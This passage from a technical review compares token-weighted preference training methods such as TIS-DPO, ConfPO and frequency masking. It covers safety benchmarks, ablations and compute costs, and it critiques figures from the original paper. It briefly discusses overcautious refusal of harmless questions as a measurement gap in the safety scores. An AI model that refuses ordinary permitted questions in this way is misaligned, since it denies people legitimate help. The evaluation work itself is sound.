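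Replacing the annotators with a reward model would make the procedure affordable, but it would then measure which tokens raise the reward model's score. If the reward model gave higher scores to long answers, tokens that led to long answers would appear valuable, and contrastive weights with the same bias would pass the test.

A more modest check uses small cases where the answer is known. Rafailov and colleagues did this when they planted two false details in a summary of a Reddit post. A developer could do the same for several hundred responses, changing one fact, adding one insult or removing one necessary warning in each, and have annotators confirm that the edit made the response worse. If the weights track the preference, the log-ratio should fall at the edited words and change little elsewhere. As a control, the developer could replace words with equally good synonyms, which should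 leave the log-ratios roughly unchanged. Missing text is harder to test because a removed warning leaves no token to receive the low score.

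## What training with the weights gains and what it costs

Tests of individual token weights can't show whether training with them produces a better model, so Liu and colleagues also compared complete training runs. They used two base models from 2023, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, and two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. Each final run lasted one epoch with $\beta = 0.1$ and a batch size of 32. They compared their method with others, including TDPO, reinforcement learning with a separate reward model (PPO), and KTO, which learns from responses marked individually as good or bad.

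### Safety and helpfulness

To measure safety, Liu and colleagues had every trained model answer harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The table shows the share of answers that Llama-Guard classified as safe.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Mistral-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA2-7B, Anthropic | Mistral-7B, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 81.2% | 56.7% | 63.3% |
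| TDPO | 75.9% | 82.3% | 55.9% | 64.8% |
| PPO | 78.7% | 84.3% | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| KTO | 79.8% | 85.5% | 57.2% | 65.8% |
| Prompt-based weights | 75.9% | 80.1% | 55.9% | 61.8% |
| SFT-based weights | 89.6% | 93.6% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| DPO-based weights | 96.7% | 98.7% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, DPO-based weights reduced unsafe answers from 25.6% to 3.3% with LLaMA2-7B and from 18.8% to 1.3% with Mistral-7B. SFT-based weights achieved 62% to 71% of the improvement from DPO-based weights in all four comparisons. Prompt-based weights did slightly worse than plain DPO in three of the four.

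The paper's text reports an improvement over the best earlier method of 26.1% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 20.0% on the Anthropic data, but its results table doesn't support those figures. In the table, the differences for DPO-based weights are 16.9 and 13.2 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, and 21.4 and 26.8 points on the Anthropic data.

Every request in the safety test is harmful, so a model that refused everything would score close to 100%. The researchers therefore also had the models follow ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and scored the answers for helpfulness with a reward model. With DPO-based weights, the helpfulness score rose from 7.9 to 8.0 for LLaMA2-7B and from 8.4 to 8.5 for Mistral-7B after training on PKU-SafeRLHF. After training on the Anthropic data, it rose from 8.4 to 9.2 for LLaMA2-7B and from 8.6 to 9.1 for Mistral-7B. With SFT-based weights, the score changed by between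 −0.3 and +0.2.

These scores make it unlikely that the models had simply learned to refuse. They don't measure how the models handle harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, where an overcautious model would do badly.

GPT-4 also compared each model's answers with the DPO model's and chose the "more helpful and safe" answer. It chose the model trained with DPO-based weights in 79% to 85% of comparisons, the one trained with SFT-based weights in 67% to 71%, and the one trained with prompt-based weights in 48% to 52%. Because the question combines helpfulness and safety, the win rates can't show how much each contributed.

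### Summaries and general instructions

The summarisation experiment used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, already fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's summaries with the dataset's preferred summaries at several sampling temperatures from 0 to 1, which control how random the choice of each token is. Both weighted versions beat DPO and TDPO, and the version with DPO-based weights did best.

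During training with DPO-based weights, the implied reward of losing summaries still fell, but that of winning summaries rose instead of falling as it does under DPO. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the weights help the model learn from the winning responses.

The two winning rewards are different quantities, however, because only one includes the weights. Suppose a token with a weight of 3 gains 0.2 in log-probability and a token with a weight of 0.61 loses 0.5. The weighted sum rises by about 0.3, but the unweighted sum falls by 0.3, so the response has become less probable. Plotting the unweighted reward for both methods would show whether the weights prevented the fall or only changed how the researchers measured it.

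To test general instruction following, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, which includes reasoning and mathematics. The average MT-Bench score was 6.6 with DPO, 6.7 with TDPO, 6.9 with SFT-based weights and 7.3 with DPO-based weights. The DPO-based weights scored higher than plain DPO in both the first turn of a conversation (7.7 against 7.1) and the second (6.8 against 6.1). GPT-4 preferred answers from the model trained with DPO-based weights to those from the DPO model in 69.2% of comparisons, a clear improvement, though smaller than on the safety data.

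Token weights are probably well suited to a safety benchmark, because the first few words of an answer often determine whether it refuses or helps, whereas the quality of an explanation depends on many words throughout.

### Equal and random weights

The equal-weights control keeps the same data and loss but sets every weight to 1. With LLaMA2-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, it produced 74.9% safe answers, compared with 96.7% with DPO-based weights. Removing the KL term while keeping the DPO-based weights lowered the result only to 95.3%, so the weights account for nearly all of the improvement.

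Prompt-based weights scored 75.9%, one point above equal weights. That difference is too small to credit to the prompts, because a separate run of TDPO, which is supposed to be the same method as TIS-DPO with equal weights, also scored 75.9%. TDPO has two versions with different KL terms, which may explain part of the gap between its score and that of equal-weight TIS-DPO.

The prompt-based and TDPO results for LLaMA2-7B also match on every automatic measure. Only the GPT-4 win rates differ. The prompt-based method scores 49.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 52.4% on the Anthropic data, while TDPO scores 52.4% and 51.1%. Liu and colleagues' version in the ICLR 2025 proceedings has the same figures. It also repeats the identical scores for LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B on the Anthropic data, which are 81.4% with SFT-based weights and 92.6% with DPO-based weights.

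With Mistral-7B, prompting did slightly worse than DPO on both datasets, and its results differed from TDPO's. Prompting did much better on pairs the model had written itself, so these results are mainly evidence against using it on text from other sources.

Random weights reduced the share of safe answers to 21%, far below plain DPO's share. But the researchers describe these weights as random numbers between $L = -0.5$ and $U = 1.5$. If they drew them uniformly, about a quarter of the weights were negative and reversed the label's effect, which estimated weights can't do.

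The 21% result therefore shows that reversing the label on a quarter of the tokens does serious damage, but not what happens when positive weights fall on the wrong words.

A fairer control would shuffle each response's estimated weights among its own tokens. This would keep the size and total of the weights and remove only the information about which token each one belongs to. Shuffling would also preserve the clamp's general tilt towards winning responses, which is lost when every weight is set to 1, so it would show how much of the large gap between equal and DPO-based weights comes from that tilt.

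### Wrong labels

When Liu and colleagues swapped 20% of the training labels, the share of safe answers fell by 9.2 points with DPO, 4.9 with SFT-based weights and 3.5 with DPO-based weights. They conclude that weighting makes training more robust to annotation errors.

The comparison looks different in terms of odds. With DPO, the odds of a safe answer fell by a factor of 1.6, from 2.9 to 1.9. They fell by the same factor with SFT-based weights, from 8.6 to 5.5, and by a factor of 2.1 with DPO-based weights, from 29 to 14. The model trained with DPO-based weights roughly doubled its share of unsafe answers, from 3.3% to 6.8%, but remained much safer than the others.

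Other measures support the researchers' conclusion better. The harm score, where lower is better and negative values are possible, rose by 1.2 with DPO and by 0.7 with either kind of weights. Helpfulness fell by 0.5 with DPO and by 0.2 with the weights. These scores have no ceiling at 100%, so the weighted models' better starting point is a less plausible explanation for their smaller losses.

The experiment used only random errors. If annotators consistently made the same mistake, such as preferring confident answers whether or not they were true, the contrastive models would learn the mistake and the weights would emphasise it.

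### Compute and storage

Liu and colleagues estimate that TIS-DPO takes about three times as much computation as DPO, counting one epoch for each of the two contrastive models and one for the final model. They therefore compared it with DPO trained for three epochs. The extra epochs raised DPO's share of safe answers from 74.4% to 79.8%, about a quarter of the improvement from TIS-DPO with DPO-based weights, which reached 96.7%.

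The GPT-4 win rates in this comparison, 66.7% and 79.3%, are the same as those against DPO trained for one epoch. They presumably come from that earlier test, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would prefer the weighted models to the three-epoch model.

The estimate of three also leaves out the scoring of the data, and the SFT recipe in the paper's appendix trains each contrastive model for three epochs, not one. Roughly, if a forward pass over one response takes one unit of compute and a backward pass takes two, a DPO epoch takes 8 units per pair: 6 to train on the two responses and 2 to run the reference model over them. Supervised fine-tuning takes 3 units per response and needs no reference model.

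| Method | Training the contrastive models | Scoring the data | Final training | Total | Relative to one DPO epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one epoch | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| DPO, three epochs | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Prompt-based weights | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 1.5 |
| SFT-based weights | 18 | 4 | 8 | 30 | 3.8 |
| DPO-based weights | 16 | 4 | 8 | 28 | 3.5 |

By this count, both trained routes used somewhat more computation than the three-epoch DPO run. The extra computation is probably too small to explain a 17-point gap, since two extra epochs improved DPO by only 5.4 points.

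The weights don't change during the final training, so a developer can compute them once and delete the contrastive models. Saving the log-ratios from before the clamp is better than saving the weights, because the developer can then try other bounds or another $\mu$ without running the models again. If the responses in PKU-SafeRLHF average 100 tokens, the log-ratios for all 166,800 pairs take up only about 67 megabytes at two bytes per token.

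Developers can store the token weights and reuse them across experiments. A developer who tries ten learning rates for the final model spends the 20 extra units for DPO-based weights only once. The total is 100 units, compared with 80 for ten runs of plain DPO, so the overhead falls to 25%.

The reference model's output is harder to store for TIS-DPO than for DPO. DPO needs only one number per position, the reference model's probability for the token that appears. The KL term in TIS-DPO compares the reference and trained models over the whole vocabulary, which takes 32,000 numbers per position for LLaMA2. In practice, the reference model has to stay in memory throughout the final training. Dropping the KL term would remove that requirement, and doing so lowered safety by only 1.4 points in the LLaMA2-7B experiment.

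Saved log-ratios are useful only for a fixed dataset. Some developers have the model write new responses after each round of training and collect new preferences on them. Each round then needs at least another scoring pass, and new contrastive models if the old ones no longer suit the model's text.

### TIS-DPO in an independent comparison

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested TIS-DPO in *TokenRatio* as one of several baselines for their own method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO). They trained fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on versions of UltraFeedback. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics.

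| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| TBPO, better of two versions | 61.0 | 70.5 |

TIS-DPO beat DPO by 0.4 and 0.6 points. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 1.1 points below TDPO, which has no token weights. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, TIS-DPO scored 3.6 and 1.4 points higher than DPO. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 1.3 and 0.9 points lower. In the CTPD experiments, the advantage was similarly small on a comparable set of benchmarks.

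These results are compatible with the large safety gains, because the benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, which preference training changes only indirectly. They suggest that the advantage on harmful requests poorly predicts performance on other tasks. The results table lists TIS-DPO only once and doesn't name the route used, although the choice of route made a large difference in the original experiments.

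One drawback is that TIS-DPO produced the least varied text of the methods compared on 100 held-out UltraFeedback prompts. Its next-token predictions had the lowest entropy, meaning that they concentrated probability on the fewest options, and its sampled answers overlapped most with one another. One possible reason is that TIS-DPO, with weights of up to 4.48, raises the probability of some winning tokens much more strongly than DPO does. Less variety may not matter for refusals, but it is worth measuring if the model will be used for stories or brainstorming.

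TBPO itself doesn't weight tokens by importance. It compares the two responses position by position, treating each token of the winning response as preferable to the token at the same position in the losing one. The loss averages these comparisons up to the end of the shorter response. Nguyen and colleagues add a correction, calculated from the text before the current token in each response, so that differences created by earlier tokens don't count as differences between the current ones. They estimate it with a small extra network in one version and from KL divergences in the other.

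The pairing of positions can be arbitrary. In the example about hacked customer data, the winning response begins "It is unethical" and the losing one "One strategy to". If each word is one token, the third comparison is between "unethical" and "to". If the winning response is twice as long as the losing one, its second half has no direct effect on training. TBPO still had the highest average for both models, and it needs no separately trained contrastive models.

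### Weights from the model's own confidence

Weights can also be derived with less compute from the probabilities that the model in training already assigns to each token. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) keeps a token in the loss only if its probability is no higher than the average for its response. It recalculates this selection during training without extra passes. The share of tokens kept starts at about 40% and rises to 45% for Mistral and 49% for Llama 3.

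ConfPO builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and averages the log-probabilities in each response. The next table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, ConfPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Arena-Hard, ConfPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base 7B | 27.1% | 28.9% | 13.8% | 16.9% |
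| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 37.0% | 39.1% | 21.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3-Base 8B | 27.0% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 48.8% | 49.1% | 32.6% | 32.8% |

The gains nearly disappear with Llama-3-Instruct, the strongest starting model. Adding the same selection to DPO helped more, raising the AlpacaEval 2 result from 18.1% to 23.3% for Mistral-Base and from 25.4% to 29.4% for Llama-3-Base. The main comparison covers nine other methods but not TIS-DPO.

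Yoon and colleagues also trained on the same number of randomly selected tokens. The AlpacaEval 2 results fell to 23.3% and 24.0% for the two base models, three to four points below SimPO with all tokens. This control gives every token a weight of zero or one, so it never reverses a label. The choice of tokens clearly matters, but a poor choice caused only a modest decline here, not a collapse.

The words a model is least confident in may not be the ones that mattered to the annotator. Suppose an annotator preferred the response "Mary Shelley wrote it, and it came out in 1828" because it names the right author, even though the date is false. Suppose also that the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.75, "Shelley" 0.98 and "1828" 0.05, and that the other seven words average 0.7. ConfPO would keep the date, which is below the response's average of 0.67, and drop both words of the name, which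 are above it. It works best when the words the model finds unlikely are also the ones people judged.

### Masking frequent tokens

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, use an even simpler rule. They pool the winning and losing responses from the first 4,000 training pairs and count the tokens. Any token that makes up more than 0.2% of the total gets a weight of 0, and every other token gets a weight of 1. The model still reads the masked tokens, so masking removes only their direct contribution to the loss.

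Such a list is short but covers much of the text. In Anthropic's dialogues, 69 frequent tokens made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens shared by the two responses in a pair. One published list has 50 entries, including "the", "is", punctuation, line breaks and the asterisks that mark bold text and bullet points.

To test whether frequent tokens carry information about preferences, the researchers edited responses and ranked them with PairRM, an existing reward model. Its rankings matched the human labels 67.8% of the time on complete responses and 51.7% on responses reduced to their frequent tokens. Removing the frequent tokens gave 61.4% agreement, compared with 56.7% when the same number of tokens were removed at random. Frequent tokens alone carry almost no information about preferences, but the edits also made the text ungrammatical, which a reward model may rank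 poorly.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the mask raised the length-adjusted result on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.7% to 52.8% and the result on Arena-Hard from 52.1% to 53.4%. Saini and colleagues don't include TIS-DPO in this comparison. The most similar method they include is SePO, which estimates token rewards with a DPO-trained model and trains only on selected tokens. SePO scored 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 52.3% on Arena-Hard, so on this data a fixed list of common tokens worked better than rewards from a trained model.

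### Gradients and label risk

GAW-PO (Dutulescu and colleagues, 2026) and PORT (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also work without contrastive models. GAW-PO lowers the penalty on tokens in the losing response whose gradients agree with the winning response, so it suits pairs whose responses share a lot of good text. PORT lowers the weight of tokens that could do the most damage if the pair's label were wrong, so it suits datasets with many doubtful labels.

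### What the cheaper methods imply

Swapping every preference label in the dataset would not change the frequency mask, or ConfPO's selection at the start of training. Neither method can therefore use the labels to identify what the annotators liked or a winning writer's habits. The mask gives a stock phrase a weight of at most 1, while contrastive models could raise it to 4.48. Masking asterisks also removes the direct reward for bullet points and bold text, which is useful if formatting is a confound and harmful if the annotators wanted it.

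If ignoring common or predictable tokens improves training, as their results suggest, some of TIS-DPO's advantage could come from giving such tokens less weight, because it counts words on which the contrastive models agree for less than words on which they differ. A run on PKU-SafeRLHF with the frequency mask instead of the estimated weights would show how much. If the mask also brought safety close to 97%, the contrastive models would hardly be worth building.

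### Choosing a route

The published experiments use different models, datasets and benchmarks, so the choices below rest partly on judgement. The compute figures are relative to one epoch of DPO and don't include collecting or generating the data.

| Data and task | First choice | Compute | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data written by other models or people | DPO-based weights | About 3.5 | Whether the model refuses harmless questions |
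| Summaries or another task with no obvious opposite prompts | DPO-based weights | About 3.5 | Whether the weights follow length |
| Responses written by the model in training, with a quality that is easy to describe | Prompt-based weights, or T-REG for milder corrections | About 1.5 | Whether rewording the prompts changes the weights |
| One writer for both responses, and a need for simple training | SFT-based weights | 2.3 to 3.8, for one to three epochs per contrastive model | Whether the models have memorised the responses |
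| Mathematics with answers a program can check | SFT-based models of correct and incorrect solutions, as in cDPO | Depends on the number of solutions | Agreement with success rates from continuations |
| Different writers, one of whom wins most pairs | DPO-based weights on a balanced selection of pairs | About 3.5 | Accuracy on pairs with the same writer |
| General instructions and little spare compute | ConfPO or the frequency mask | About 1 | Performance against plain DPO with tuned settings |
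| Many doubtful labels | PORT, or DPO-based weights if compute allows | About 1, or 3.5 | Results on a small set with verified labels |
| New responses after every round of training | ConfPO | About 1 | Whether the text becomes less varied |
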